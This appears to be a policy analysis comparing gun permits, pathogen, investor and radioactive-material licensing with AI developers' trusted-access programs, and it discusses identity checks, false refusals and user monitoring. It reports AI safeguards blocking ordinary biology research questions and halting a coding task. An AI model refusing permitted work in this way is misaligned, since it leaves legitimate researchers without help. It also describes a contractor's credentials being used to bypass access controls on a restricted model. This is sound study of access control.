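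Daniel Webster, a gun policy researcher at Johns Hopkins University, co-authored all five of these studies, and they draw on the same two states, so they aren't five independent confirmations. In the 2024 edition of *The Science of Gun Policy*, the research organization RAND did not give permit laws its highest evidence rating, "supportive." It reserves that rating for conclusions that several rigorous studies support, such as the finding that laws on storing guns away from children reduce injuries and deaths among young people.

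Even so, this evidence is far stronger than the evidence for any other access test in this comparison. Gun deaths fell relative to other states after one state adopted a permit law, and rose after another ended its law. Something else could explain either result, but a single alternative explanation for both would have to account for opposite changes in different states and decades.

### Features of the gates that seem to work

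McCourt and colleagues also studied Maryland and Pennsylvania, which extended background checks to private handgun sales without adopting a permit system like Connecticut's. They found no decrease in gun homicides or suicides there. Both systems screen for many of the same disqualifying records, so how officials carry out the checks may matter as much as the criteria.

One likely reason is that buyers have to visit the police. A straw purchaser, someone with a clean record who buys a gun for a person barred from buying one, may be willing to mislead a shopkeeper but not a sheriff. Fingerprinting also makes it harder to use another person's identity. For AI access, asking for a selfie and a photo of an ID would probably do less to deter a person secretly applying for someone else than requiring an appointment with an official.

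Permits also take time, which probably explains part of the effect on suicide. Many people who kill themselves would pass a background check, but a delay gives a crisis time to subside. Delay would do much less to stop a ransomware gang, which can apply weeks before it needs the model. An AI developer therefore shouldn't expect a similar process to reduce attacks by 28 or 40 percent.

A record check is more useful when earlier misconduct leaves a record. It will find an assault conviction but miss a hacker who has never been caught. The AI programs of 2026 rely on employers for background checks, if they require them at all, and criminal records from other countries can be hard to get. A developer could still refuse applicants with known convictions for computer crime, though this would exclude only a fraction of attackers.

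Finally, officials need to be able to take permission away. In Florida, authorities acted against doctors whose prescribing was causing harm. Under the pathogen program, everyone must renew their approval at least every three years, and laboratories must report immediately when they end someone's access. Missouri's permits expired after 30 days, so a recent conviction could stop a purchase.

These features are plausible reasons for success, but no study has separated their effects. Connecticut introduced the police check, the training and the higher minimum age together, and Florida took several measures at once.

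### What years without a disaster can prove

The Select Agent Program reports that, since it began in 2003, work in regulated laboratories has caused no known illness or death among the general public. This is weak evidence that the program's checks work, because insider attacks may be rare even without them. Suppose that, without the program, an insider would carry out an attack once every 20 years on average. If attacks happen at random, there would still be a 33 percent chance of no attack in the 22 years to the end of 2024. If the program cut the risk in half, the chance would be 58 percent, which is less than twice as high.

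The anthrax letters exposed specific weaknesses in how the Army vetted its staff, but researchers can't tell from one attack how often such vetting fails. Gun homicides are much more common than such attacks. Missouri had around 300 a year, so researchers could detect a change of 60 within a few years.

AI access programs fall between these extremes. Computer intrusions are common, so a developer that can trace them to its users might learn within a few years whether stricter vetting reduces misuse. With biological capabilities, the developer could wait decades without learning whether its vetting had prevented a catastrophe or nobody had tried to cause one.

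## Checking that applicants are who they say they are

A good criterion does little if nobody checks whether applicants meet it. In undercover tests, many firms that set up companies did not ask customers for identification, and two sellers shipped radioactive material to government investigators who used forged licenses. Better checks would have stopped some of these transactions, but even a perfect identity check would not reveal whether an applicant intends harm.

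### Taking an investor's word

Under Rule 506(b), companies can usually take an investor's word that they are accredited. The SEC's *Assessing Accredited Investors under Regulation D* explains that companies using Rule 506(c), which lets them advertise, must take "reasonable steps to verify" it. They can check income against tax forms and assets against bank or brokerage statements, according to LexBlog's *SEC No Action Letter Streamlines Verification of Accredited Investors for Issuers* (2025).

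On March 12, 2025, the SEC's staff approved an easier method in a no-action letter, which means they won't recommend enforcement against companies that meet certain conditions. Crowell & Moring's *SEC Issues No Action Letter Clarifying Accredited Investor Verification Under Rule* lists the main conditions. The company must require a minimum investment of at least $200,000 from individuals or $1 million from organizations. Each investor must also state in writing which part of the accredited-investor definition they meet and that no third party financed the minimum investment. The law firm Dechert adds that the company can't rely on these statements if it knows they are false.

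A $200,000 payment is better evidence of wealth than a signature, which costs nothing. Most people who can put that much into one private offering probably have a lot more. But the payment proves only that the investor had $200,000. A retired electrician with $500,000 in savings and a modest income doesn't qualify, and his bank statements would show it. Under the letter, he could falsely state that he qualifies, invest $200,000 and pass, unless the company knew the truth. He would then have 40 percent of his savings in one investment, the kind of risk the rule is supposed to keep him from taking.

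Between July 2024 and June 2025, companies raised $378 billion under Rule 506(b), the route with less checking, and only $24 billion under Rule 506(c), according to Free Writings' *Staff Report from the Office of the Advocate for Small Business Capital* (2026). These figures leave out pooled funds, such as hedge funds, and more than eight of the twelve months came before the letter. The legal research site beSpacific reports that all Regulation D offerings together, including funds, raised $2.4 trillion in 2025, up from $2.1 trillion the year before. That total doesn't separate the two routes, so we can't tell from it whether the letter has made verified offerings more popular.

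The paperwork may explain part of the gap, since investors may not want to hand their tax returns to a startup. But companies that already know enough wealthy people don't need to advertise, so they would probably use Rule 506(b) even if verification were no burden.

### Firms that set up companies for strangers

AI developers often ask organizations for a business registration. How much a registration proves depends on how carefully someone checked the people behind the company when it was set up. The best evidence on this comes from an experiment with shell companies, which exist legally but do no business of their own. Most have lawful uses, such as holding property, but criminals use them to hide who controls their money.

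International rules require authorities to be able to find out who really owns a company. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, wrote these rules, and more than 180 countries have committed to them. In practice, compliance depends largely on the firms that set up companies for clients, because they are in the best position to ask for identification.

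In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether these firms ask customers for identity documents. Posing as 21 fictitious consultants, they sent 7,466 emails to 3,773 firms in 182 countries, asking what it would cost to set up a company and which identity documents the firm would need. They randomly varied how risky the customer seemed. Some customers looked harmless, while others showed signs of corruption or links to terrorism.

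Of the firms that replied, 22 percent asked for no identity documents. Another 26 percent or so asked for some identification but not for the certified copy that the researchers counted as full compliance.

Obvious warning signs made little difference. Firms were less likely to reply to customers who seemed to pose a corruption risk, but those that did reply were less likely to ask for certified documents. Firms were more cautious about possible terrorists, though some still offered them anonymous companies. Reminding firms of the rules had no significant effect, even when the email mentioned penalties. Firms followed the rules less often when the customer offered to pay extra. An AI developer has a similar conflict of interest when a large customer wants quick approval.

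Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022) calculated in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour* that, to get one offer of an untraceable company, a customer would have to approach on average more than 25 firms in tax havens, 12 in developing countries and about 10 in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich. Pressure from richer countries had led many tax havens to tighten their laws, and the stricter laws seem to have changed what firms did. In several countries that regulate these firms, the firms almost always asked for identification.

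The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 approaches. The table shows how firms responded in each round, as a percentage of all approaches.

| Response | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5 | 61.9 |
| Refusal | 10.5 | 14.5 |
| Asked for certified identification | 9.7 | 5.6 |
| Asked for identification, but not a certified copy | 10.2 | 9.1 |
| Offered a company without identification | 8.7 | 10.0 |

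Governments introduced many new rules on company ownership in the decade between the two rounds, but firms complied no better. The apparent decline may not be real, because it is small and the rounds covered different groups of firms. The figures don't show why so many firms never replied. Some may have suspected the customer, while others may ignore foreign inquiries. Because the experiment recorded what firms asked for, it doesn't show how many would have spotted a forged passport.

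One of the main reforms created public registers of company owners. When Findley and colleagues wrote in 2022, owners had to declare themselves but didn't have to prove who they were. The British register included an owner named Jesus Christ whose country of residence was "Heaven," and an AI developer that looked up the company would have found a valid entry.

Banks did little better at telling risky customers from safe ones. In *Banking bad*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) used shell companies to request accounts from internationally connected banks around the world. Some of the companies posed a high risk of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, and others were innocuous. Banks are supposed to check risky customers more closely, but they treated the two groups almost alike. The amount of money a customer offered to bring also made little difference, so greed doesn't explain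 the result. The researchers suggest that banks may follow their usual routines whoever the customer is.

OpenAI also uses know-your-customer checks, and the banks' results show that a company can carry out these checks without judging risk. A developer could run a similar experiment on its own reviewers by sending them invented applications, some with warning signs, and counting how often they notice the signs.

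### Undercover tests of radioactive material licenses

Hospitals, factories and construction companies use radioactive material, but a terrorist could combine it with explosives to make a "dirty bomb." US buyers of dangerous quantities need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from a state the NRC has authorized to issue licenses. GAO, the audit agency that also studied the accredited-investor rule, has tested this system with invented companies three times since 2006. The table gives the year GAO published each result.

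| Year | What GAO tried | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Two license applications | The NRC approved one. GAO withdrew the other when state officials said they would visit. |
| 2016 | Three license applications | Officials visited all three sites. They refused two applications and approved one. |
| 2022 | Three orders with forged licenses | Two sellers shipped the material. The third order failed because someone recognized the forgery. |

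In the 2007 test, the NRC took about four weeks to license a company that existed only on paper, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007). Two suppliers then agreed to sell the company more material than its license allowed. The NRC suspended its licensing program while it worked out what to fix, and issued new guidance on when officials should meet or visit applicants.

Visits seem to have helped a lot. Officials made or planned a visit for four of the five applications in the first two tests, and only one of those four succeeded. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2016) reports that in that case the official accepted the applicant's assurances without examining important parts of the business. Five applications are too few for a reliable success rate, and GAO put little effort into making its companies look real, so a determined group might succeed more often. In 2019 the NRC updated its guidance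 to require an in-person visit to every applicant that officials don't already know.

In the most recent test, GAO forged licenses instead of applying for them. *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that GAO investigators paid two sellers and refused the shipments on delivery. The radioactive material was category 3, the middle of five danger levels. Handling it without shielding for several hours could cause permanent injury, and GAO estimated that a dirty bomb containing it could cause billions of dollars in economic damage.

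Two different checks failed in these tests. In 2007 and 2016, the regulator issued a real license to a fake company and would have confirmed it to any seller who called. In 2022 the licenses were forged, and a call to the regulator would have exposed them. As with the nursing diplomas, confirming a credential with its issuer exposes a forgery but not a credential the issuer should have refused to grant.

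GAO recommended that the NRC immediately require sellers to confirm category 3 licenses with the regulator. The NRC agreed with the idea but wanted to introduce the requirement through its normal rulemaking. In the meantime, it reminded sellers of their existing duties, according to the NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*. The agency also stressed that the public had never been in danger, because GAO had kept control of the operation.

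In March 2024 the NRC's commissioners split 2 to 2 on whether to propose the new rule, and GAO reported that the agency had taken no further action by March 2026. The NRC has also been working on features that would make licenses harder to forge, but it postponed that work in favor of other projects. It now expects to finish in early 2027, almost five years after GAO published the results.

An AI developer can change its rules much faster than a federal commission can. It can't visit thousands of individual applicants, and demanding more proof from everyone would turn away some honest people who lack it. But it could visit organizations that want the most dangerous capabilities, or at least talk to the people who would use them.

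### The unauthorized use of Claude Mythos

*Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing. The article was published two weeks later and cites documents and a person who asked not to be named.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reports that one member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. The group used leaked information and that person's credentials to find Mythos, then kept using it regularly, though reportedly not for hacking. Screenshots and a live demonstration supported this account.

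Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview" through an outside vendor's systems, and that it had found no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems. The company uses a small number of vendors to help develop its models, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Anthropic probes unauthorised access to Mythos AI model* (2026). These reports date from the first days of the investigation, so some details may have turned out to be wrong.

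If they are right, vetting the companies in Project Glasswing more carefully wouldn't have prevented the incident, because the group came in through a vendor. An identity check on the contractor's employee wouldn't have prevented it either, because the employee was a real person with a real job and valid access. A physical security key is also much less useful when its owner wants to let others in.

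Other controls could have helped more, such as giving a vendor's employees access only to the models they are evaluating, and only from devices the vendor manages. Anthropic now requires company-controlled devices and accounts for the upper tiers of its Cyber Verification Program, which makes it harder for an approved user to share access with friends.

The risk of a leak also grows with the number of people who have access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought that thousands of people at the roughly 40 approved companies probably had access to Mythos and that a leak was close to inevitable. Lindner's figure is a guess, but with thousands of people, a leak can be likely even if almost all of them are trustworthy. If 4,000 people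 have access and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of sharing it improperly in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 86 percent. With 200 people, it would be about 10 percent.

A developer that approves an organization should therefore ask how many of its employees need the model. Anthropic's limits of 75 and 25 users in its upper tiers address this risk.

Anthropic has also reported large numbers of fraudulent accounts in connection with distillation, the training of one AI model on another model's answers.

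### What each check proves

Each common check establishes one fact about an applicant or an account, and a developer can easily read more into it.

| Check | What it proves when it works | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Photo ID with a live selfie | The applicant is a particular person | Whether that person works where they say they do |
| Business registry | A legal entity with that name exists | Who controls it, and whether the applicant may act for it |
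| Certificate lookup | A named person holds a qualification | Whether the applicant is that person |
| Hardware passkey | Whoever is signing in has the registered device | Whether the device is in its owner's hands |

The last row refers to a passkey stored on a physical security key. It protects the account every time someone signs in, while the other three checks happen before approval.

Checking each of an applicant's credentials separately doesn't prove that they all apply to that person. Suppose someone applies on behalf of a small security firm with a genuine passport, the firm's real registration number and a valid certificate number. All three would pass a lookup, but the applicant may have left the firm last year, and the certificate may belong to another person with the same name. The developer also has to confirm that the applicant still works for the firm and is the person who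 earned the certificate. It could contact the firm using details from an independent source, and ask the certificate's issuer to match more than the name. OpenAI's biology program similarly asks applicants to prove their affiliation and their authority to act for the institution.

None of these checks reveals intent. A penetration tester who plans to break into a competitor's network would get the same results as an honest colleague.

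### Why identity checks still help

Having to apply under a real name deters some attackers, depending on whether they expect to be prosecuted. A student in Ohio who is curious about ransomware has good reason to worry about the police, but a criminal in a country that won't extradite hackers has less, and may not mind giving a real name.

A verified identity also helps investigators work out who was responsible for an attack. Suppose a hospital finds malicious code on its network, and the developer can match that code to one user's requests. The investigation may end there if the account is tied only to a throwaway email address, but if the user's identity was verified, investigators know whom to question. Even if that person is innocent, they can say when they lost control of the account or who else had access to it. This works only if the developer has kept the relevant records.

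The third benefit of identity checks is that they make it harder for expelled users to return. Without a check, an expelled user can open a new account the same day. Suppose a developer takes five days on average to notice misuse. An attacker who can return immediately has access almost all the time. If a new identity takes three weeks to obtain, the same attacker has access for five days out of every 26, or about 19 percent of the time. An attacker who can't get another identity has access for five days in total.

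Identity checks therefore make detection much more valuable, because even quick detection achieves little if the people caught can come straight back. Being able to keep people out also helps little if the developer never notices misuse.

Expelling an organization is harder, because its owners can register a new company under another name. The shell-company experiment suggests that many firms would help them do so without asking who they are. A developer that records only a company's name and registration number wouldn't recognize that the new company has the same owners. The developer needs to verify the identities of the people who own and run each organization it approves, so it can refuse them if they apply again.

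## Counting the legitimate users a gate turns away

After Congress tightened the wealth test for investors in 2010, the number of new US firms fell by about 2 percent. After it abolished a special permit for prescribing an addiction medicine, the number of prescribers rose by 27 percent within a year, but the number of patients rose by only about 2 percent. Outsiders can't make similar estimates for AI companies' access programs because neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published how many applicants it refuses.

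### Why false refusals are hard to see

A developer that mistakenly admits an attacker may eventually find out, because an attack has victims and often leaves evidence. Mistakenly refusing a legitimate user is much harder to notice. If a developer turns away a volunteer who would have found a flaw in hospital software, the flaw remains, and nobody will connect a later break-in with the refusal. Many legitimate users also never apply, because they can't afford the plan or assume they would be refused.

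Successful appeals give a rough minimum for the number of legitimate users a gate turns away. Suppose a developer refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them appeal and 60 win. At least 60 refusals were probably mistaken, but the developer can't assume that 60 percent of all refusals were mistaken, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. It would learn more by carefully investigating 100 refusals chosen at random. If 80 of those applicants were legitimate, about 800 of the 1,000 probably were.

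Neither method counts people who never applied. To estimate how much a gate harms them and everyone who would have benefited from their work, researchers can study what happens when the access rule changes.

### When home equity stopped counting

Until the Dodd-Frank Act changed the rule in July 2010, people could count their home equity toward the $1 million net worth test for accredited investors. Lindsey and Stein (2020), in *Angels, Entrepreneurship, and Employment Dynamics*, estimated that the change reduced the share of households that qualified from 10.4 percent to 8.4 percent, so almost a fifth of accredited households lost their status.

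About 61 percent of the households that lost accreditation rated their own financial literacy as excellent, compared with 67 percent of those that kept it. Self-ratings are weak evidence of knowledge, but these give little reason to think the new rule removed only people who couldn't judge an investment.

Lindsey and Stein compared how the rate of new business formation changed in states that lost a large share of their accredited households with how it changed in states that lost a much smaller share. On average, the new rule reduced the rate by about 0.2 percentage points from a base of 7 to 10 percent a year, or roughly 2 percent fewer new firms. The loss was concentrated among firms with fewer than ten employees. Total employment did not measurably fall, and existing small, young firms added jobs, perhaps because they had fewer new competitors.

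The researchers tested whether the housing crash could explain the result instead, since it also hit some states harder than others. When they repeated the analysis using home values and earlier price swings in place of lost accreditation, they found no effect on new firms.

Lindsey and Stein couldn't measure angel investment, in which individuals put their own money into startups, because most of it leaves no public record. They inferred the effect using surveys suggesting that angels back at least 10 percent of new firms with employees. If all the missing firms would have had angel backing, a 2 percent fall in new firms means a fall of just under 20 percent in angel-backed ones. That matches the share of households that lost accreditation, but the estimate depends on a rough survey figure.

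Many of the missing firms seem to have had a chance of succeeding. In the states that lost more investors, wages at new firms fell relative to wages at other firms, especially for college graduates, which suggests that some of the missing startups would have competed for skilled workers. The study didn't estimate how much money the excluded households avoided losing, so it shows a downside of the stricter rule but not whether the benefits outweighed it.

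Most of the excluded households probably never noticed. Thomas (2020), in *Redefining Accredited Investor*, cites an estimate that only 300,000 of about 10 million eligible investors had put money into private offerings. The harm came from excluding the few who would have invested, and much of it fell on founders and employees. Similarly, refusing an AI hacking model to 100 people who would rarely use it may do less harm than refusing it to one person who maintains software that thousands of hospitals use.

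### When doctors no longer needed a waiver

Buprenorphine reduces cravings and withdrawal symptoms in people addicted to opioids. Until January 2023, US clinicians needed a federal permission called an X-waiver to prescribe it for addiction, in addition to their usual DEA registration. Doctors originally had to complete eight hours of training to get the waiver. *The Effect of Federal Policy Changes on Buprenorphine Prescribing in Massachusetts* (Hayes, Cash and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 5 percent of licensed physicians had an X-waiver in 2020.

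In 2021, officials dropped the training requirement for clinicians treating up to 30 patients. *Buprenorphine Prescribing Characteristics Following Relaxation of X-Waiver Training Requirements* examined 33 communities in four states and found that the number of clinicians with waivers grew faster in three of the states, but the number of patients generally did not increase. Congress then abolished the waiver.

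The table includes national figures from the University of Michigan's *It's easier now to treat opioid addiction with medication* and an Associated Press story in the Dayton Daily News. The Massachusetts figures come from Hayes and colleagues, and the last row comes from *Assessing the Initial Impact of X-Waiver Elimination on Buprenorphine Prescribing* (2026), which used electronic health records.

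| Measure | Before abolition | After abolition |
|---|---|---|
| US prescribers, December 2022 and 2023 | About 42,100 | 53,600 |
| US patients filling prescriptions, 2022 and 2023 | About 828,000 | About 845,000 |
| US patients starting treatment, December 2022 and 2023 | 46,500 | 48,200 |
| Massachusetts patients in a typical month, year before and year after | 37,014 | 35,745 |
| Newly diagnosed patients prescribed buprenorphine, 2021–22 and 2023–24 | 18.8 percent | 19.6 percent |

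Nationally, the number of buprenorphine patients rose by about 1.5 for each additional prescriber, compared with an average of almost 20 patients per prescriber before the waiver ended. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *More Reforms Needed to Boost Buprenorphine Uptake* (2025) describes research that followed prescribing through 2024. The number of prescribers kept growing after the waiver ended, but growth in patient numbers stalled.

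Abolishing the waiver may have helped more than these totals suggest, because some patients may have gained a prescriber while others lost the insurance that paid for their buprenorphine. In 2023 states resumed checking whether people still qualified for Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, after suspending those checks during the pandemic. *A Canary in the Coal Mine* (Calcaterra, 2025) summarizes a study linking the resulting loss of coverage to interruptions in buprenorphine treatment.

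The health records study fits this explanation. The odds of a newly diagnosed patient starting buprenorphine were 14 percent higher after abolition, adjusted for patients' characteristics. But the study compared only two periods, so something else that changed between them could explain the increase.

Patients also faced barriers unrelated to the waiver. Some insurers required approval before paying, some pharmacies didn't stock the drug, and several states limited prescribing by nurses and physician assistants. Stigma discouraged both patients and doctors. Practical help for clinicians seems to have expanded treatment when permission to prescribe alone did not. In Michigan, a program that gave clinicians free consultations and training increased the number of prescribers and patients in the counties it reached, while counties still waiting for it saw no such rise.

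Counting every doctor without a waiver as a false refusal would therefore have greatly exaggerated how much treatment the gate prevented. An AI developer could make the same mistake by assuming each newly approved hospital will fix its software. A hospital with one overworked IT employee may get a long list of flaws from the model and have no time to fix them. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, announced in September 2026, commits $1 billion to subsidized access, training and technical support for people who protect essential services. If the buprenorphine experience is a guide, the training and support could matter as much as the access.

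### How wealth becomes an indirect test

None of the AI programs sets a minimum income, but several requirements cost money. Anthropic doesn't offer its Cyber Verification Program on its free plan, and the program's two upper tiers require an Enterprise plan or an API account. A subscription price that matters little to a security professional in New York may stop a student or volunteer in a poorer country.

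Security audits are a larger expense. Anthropic accepts several kinds of proof from companies with their own red teams, including ISO 27001 certificates and SOC 2 Type II reports. Auditors usually base their price on the client's size and systems. An audit that cost $30,000, including preparation, would be 10 percent of annual revenue for a company that earns $300,000, but 0.003 percent for one that earns $1 billion.

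Companies can avoid the audit by offering another accepted proof, such as an annual report with a cybersecurity section or a bug bounty program. But few small private companies publish such a report, and a bug bounty program also costs money.

Anthropic's rules are easier to meet for firms that test other companies' security, because earning a CVE credit takes skill and time rather than a large budget. A consultant who works alone has fewer ways to qualify, because small firms without such proof need two certified testers.

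Business registration is often cheap, but some legitimate users have no business to register. For example, volunteers who maintain a free program together may not have formed a legal organization. They can apply individually for the lowest tier, but they can't reach the tiers that allow exploit development.

The contract can also deter smaller applicants. OpenAI's cybersecurity terms for organizations require the customer to promise to cover OpenAI's costs, much as its biology terms do, and the usual limits on the customer's liability don't apply. A large bank can accept that risk, but one claim could bankrupt a three-person firm. The firm's owner might sensibly decide not to sign, and OpenAI would never record a refusal.

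An expensive requirement can still be justified if it prevents enough harm. Stolen access is a danger, and an auditor may find weaknesses that an owner has missed. But a developer should check whether cheaper evidence would work as well. For a firm with three employees, a short inspection of their devices and sign-in settings might show as much about the account's security as a full audit.

### Complaints from researchers

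The accounts below come from OpenAI's user forum. Nobody has independently confirmed them, and people with a grievance are more likely to post than people whose applications went smoothly, so the accounts can't show how often legitimate users are refused.

In a thread called *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a biomedical researcher says Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, stopped partway through a research task before a deadline. The researcher got a message that eligible researchers could apply for trusted access, and worries that this will favor selected institutions over scientists in Brazil and other countries where resources are already scarce.

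A virologist in Taiwan reports in the same thread that OpenAI's safeguards blocked a question about whether acidity inside cells changes during an enterovirus infection. The virologist's university has no institutional account, so the virologist pays for a personal one and therefore can't apply. An immunology student in the United States says the restrictions affect about half of their work, and suggests that OpenAI let individuals qualify each year with a background check and proof that they work in the field.

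Confusion about the rules can also keep people out. In *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, csernab thought biology access was limited to the United States or hard for individuals to get. A support representative replied with a link to the application but didn't say whether either was true.

*"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* describes a security researcher at a large company who applied as an individual for access to AI hacking capabilities. The researcher passed the identity check, but OpenAI still rejected the application. Anthropic had approved the same person immediately. A coworker got into OpenAI's program after trying several devices, so the researcher suspected a software fault. Support replied that the program allowed no retries or appeals. If the researcher is right, better criteria would not have prevented the refusal,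 but a human reviewer might have corrected it on appeal.

The evidence on academic access is more systematic. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programs that offer researchers AI tools or computing power. Most offered free seats or credits rather than looser safeguards. Five of the ten accepted only certain types of institution.

Lavinda also reports receiving a 25-seat AI workspace for a research team. The university required a review even for free AI tools, and 18 days after Lavinda requested the review, nobody had given a substantive answer. This is only one case, but the provider could count the workspace as a successful award while the team still lacked permission for the planned work. Seven of the ten programs reported no measure of use or results. Lavinda proposes tracking how many awards recipients use and how long they take to start.

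### The argument over concentrated access

Critics also object to how much power access programs give a few companies and the US government. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense and security think tank RUSI, accepts that there are reasonable arguments for tiered access but asks who sets the tiers, whether the criteria are public and what refused applicants can do about it. In June, the US government barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. RUSI expects such restrictions to push other countries toward building their own models or relying on open-weight ones, including Chinese models.

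Leicht argues in *Cut Off* that even honest customers will struggle to get the best models. Running them takes so much computing power that each new customer competes with existing ones, and developers may favor those who pay the most or those the US government prefers. Start-ups that can't afford lawyers and lobbyists would have to use more limited products. Leicht thinks the security concerns are genuine and proposes building more data centers and strengthening defenses so that developers have less reason to restrict access.

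Smaller defenders could become more exposed if large companies get the best tools first. A criminal who finds that a bank has fixed its systems may attack a small clinic instead. The risk to the clinic depends partly on which of its software is vulnerable. Microsoft can fix flaws in Windows for everyone, but if the flaws are in an old patient database that only a few clinics use, someone at the clinic or its supplier probably needs access to the tools.

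OpenAI itself makes a similar argument in its cybersecurity action plan. It opposes limiting these models to "a very small number of approved partners," because attackers won't wait for defenders to catch up. OpenAI and Anthropic both let individuals apply for their lowest tiers of cybersecurity access.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* explains why the company didn't open its strongest model to everyone sooner. It needed safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse and precise enough to allow legitimate work, and it said it had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had. In the same announcement, Anthropic added about 150 organizations from over 15 countries to the 50 initial partners, according to RTTNews' *Anthropic boosts Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in 15 countries*. It planned to admit more infrastructure providers, open-source maintainers and safety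 testers, in the United States and abroad, and to offer similar abilities to many more organizations through its Cyber Verification Program.

Anthropic has kept part of that promise by letting organizations and individuals apply, since October, for looser safeguards on Mythos models. This answers some of the criticism about defensive work. It is less of an answer for exploit development, which both companies mostly reserve for organizations, and for biology, where OpenAI doesn't admit individuals acting alone. Outsiders could judge the promise of wider access more easily if developers said in advance which safeguard tests a model must pass before they open it to more people.

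### What developers have published

OpenAI said in April that it was expanding its cybersecurity program to "thousands" of individuals and "hundreds" of teams. Anthropic has said how many partners Glasswing has. Neither appears to have published how many people applied to any of its programs, how many it refused or how many appealed.

The number of people a developer approves reveals very little about how many legitimate users it turns away. A developer that approves 5,000 people has refused 9 percent of applicants if 5,500 applied, but 90 percent if 50,000 did. Even the refusal rate wouldn't show how many of the refusals were mistakes.

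Anthropic has disclosed that if an organization applies for an upper tier and qualifies for a lower one, it gets the lower tier while Anthropic reviews the rest of the application. A security team can then start defensive work during a long review, so a slow or mistaken decision does less damage.

Every year, the US program for dangerous pathogens publishes its refusals, the reasons for them and the results of appeals. AI developers could do the same without revealing the details of their checks, and could give separate figures for individuals and organizations and for each country. They could also report how many rejected applicants succeed when they reapply. A high success rate would be a reason to reexamine the original refusals, although some of those applicants will have succeeded because they brought better evidence.

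## Monitoring admitted users and measuring whether the gate works

Checks at entry can't prevent all misuse, because people change their plans, share their access or lie well enough to get in. Developers also need to monitor approved users. Banks have combined identity checks with monitoring for decades. They spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on these controls, yet by most estimates authorities recover less than 5 percent of criminal money.

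### What screening at entry misses

Suppose a program admits 9,000 people and none of them intends any harm. If 1 in 3,000 changes their mind in a given year, three will misuse the model that year, and no check at entry could have caught them. If the FBI is right, Bruce Ivins mailed the anthrax letters after working at Fort Detrick for about two decades. Honest applicants may also let others use their access, as a contractor's employee reportedly did with Claude Mythos Preview.

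*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind would limit dangerous models to vetted users, monitor those users, and possibly restrict anyone who often triggers the monitors.

A gate also makes monitoring more practical. If a monitor wrongly flags 1 user in 1,000 each week, it produces 10,000 false alarms among 10 million users but only nine among 9,000. A small team can investigate nine cases properly, but it needs a record of what the users asked. This is why OpenAI has warned that it may limit access for customers who don't let it store their prompts.

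### How "Know Your Scientist" would work

*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) proposes a scheme to check the users of AI tools that design proteins or predict their structure, because nobody can yet reliably predict whether a newly designed protein is dangerous. Software can compare a design with known pathogens, but a new design may resemble none of them.

Under the scheme, a researcher applies through a university, company or other research institution instead of directly to the host, the organization that runs the tool. The institution confirms who the researcher is and why they need the tool, then vouches for them. The host decides which institutions to trust. It might consider whether an institution has a biosafety committee or has followed the rules in the past, and it would demand more for a tool that can design whole genomes than for a small protein model. It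 would also refuse anyone on government sanctions or terrorism lists.

Once the researcher has access, software compares each design with known pathogens and harmful functions. If a design raises concern, the host can withhold it while a person checks it against the researcher's declared purpose. For example, someone developing an influenza vaccine has a good reason to generate sequences that resemble viral proteins, but someone who said they were studying mitochondrial genomes (the small set of genes in a cell's energy-producing parts) probably doesn't.

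The host also follows each user over time, looking for repeated flags, unusual patterns of access and other signs that the work doesn't match its description. When there are enough of these signs, a person reviews the case before the user loses access. An institution that keeps vouching for people who misuse the tool can lose access for all its researchers. Hosts would also share lists of the people and institutions they had expelled, so that a user couldn't just move to another provider.

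Comparing behavior with a declared purpose works best against careless attackers, because a careful one would declare a purpose, such as work on an influenza vaccine, that explains the requests they plan to make. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that slow, careful misuse by an insider is hard to detect, and that a government could set up a front institution. The penalty for institutions could also backfire, because a university that discovers misuse may keep quiet to protect its other researchers' access.

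### What counts as proof of legitimacy

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a report for the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, relies less on a single institution's word. It sorts tools into four levels of risk. Anyone could download a level 1 tool. For a full copy of a level 2 tool, users would need a working email address or phone number and a connection to a relevant institution or group.

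Level 3 adds a stronger identity check, such as a video call or government ID, and evidence that the applicant belongs to the scientific community, such as publications. At level 4 the developer also checks the specific project, for example by looking at the grant or calling a colleague who knows the plans. These requirements drop by one level if the developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets users send requests to it, because the developer can then see how users use the model and cut off their access.

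Wybitul would base the check on the subject of the answer rather than on the tool. A general-purpose model would explain basic biology to everyone, but might require proof of identity before explaining a gene-editing protocol and a biosafety certificate before discussing certain features of viral surface proteins. The aim is to stop attackers from splitting one harmful question into several that look harmless.

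| | Feldman and colleagues | Carter and Butchello | Wybitul |
|---|---|---|---|
| What determines the checks | Risk of the tool | Risk of the tool, and whether users get a full copy | Subject of the answer |
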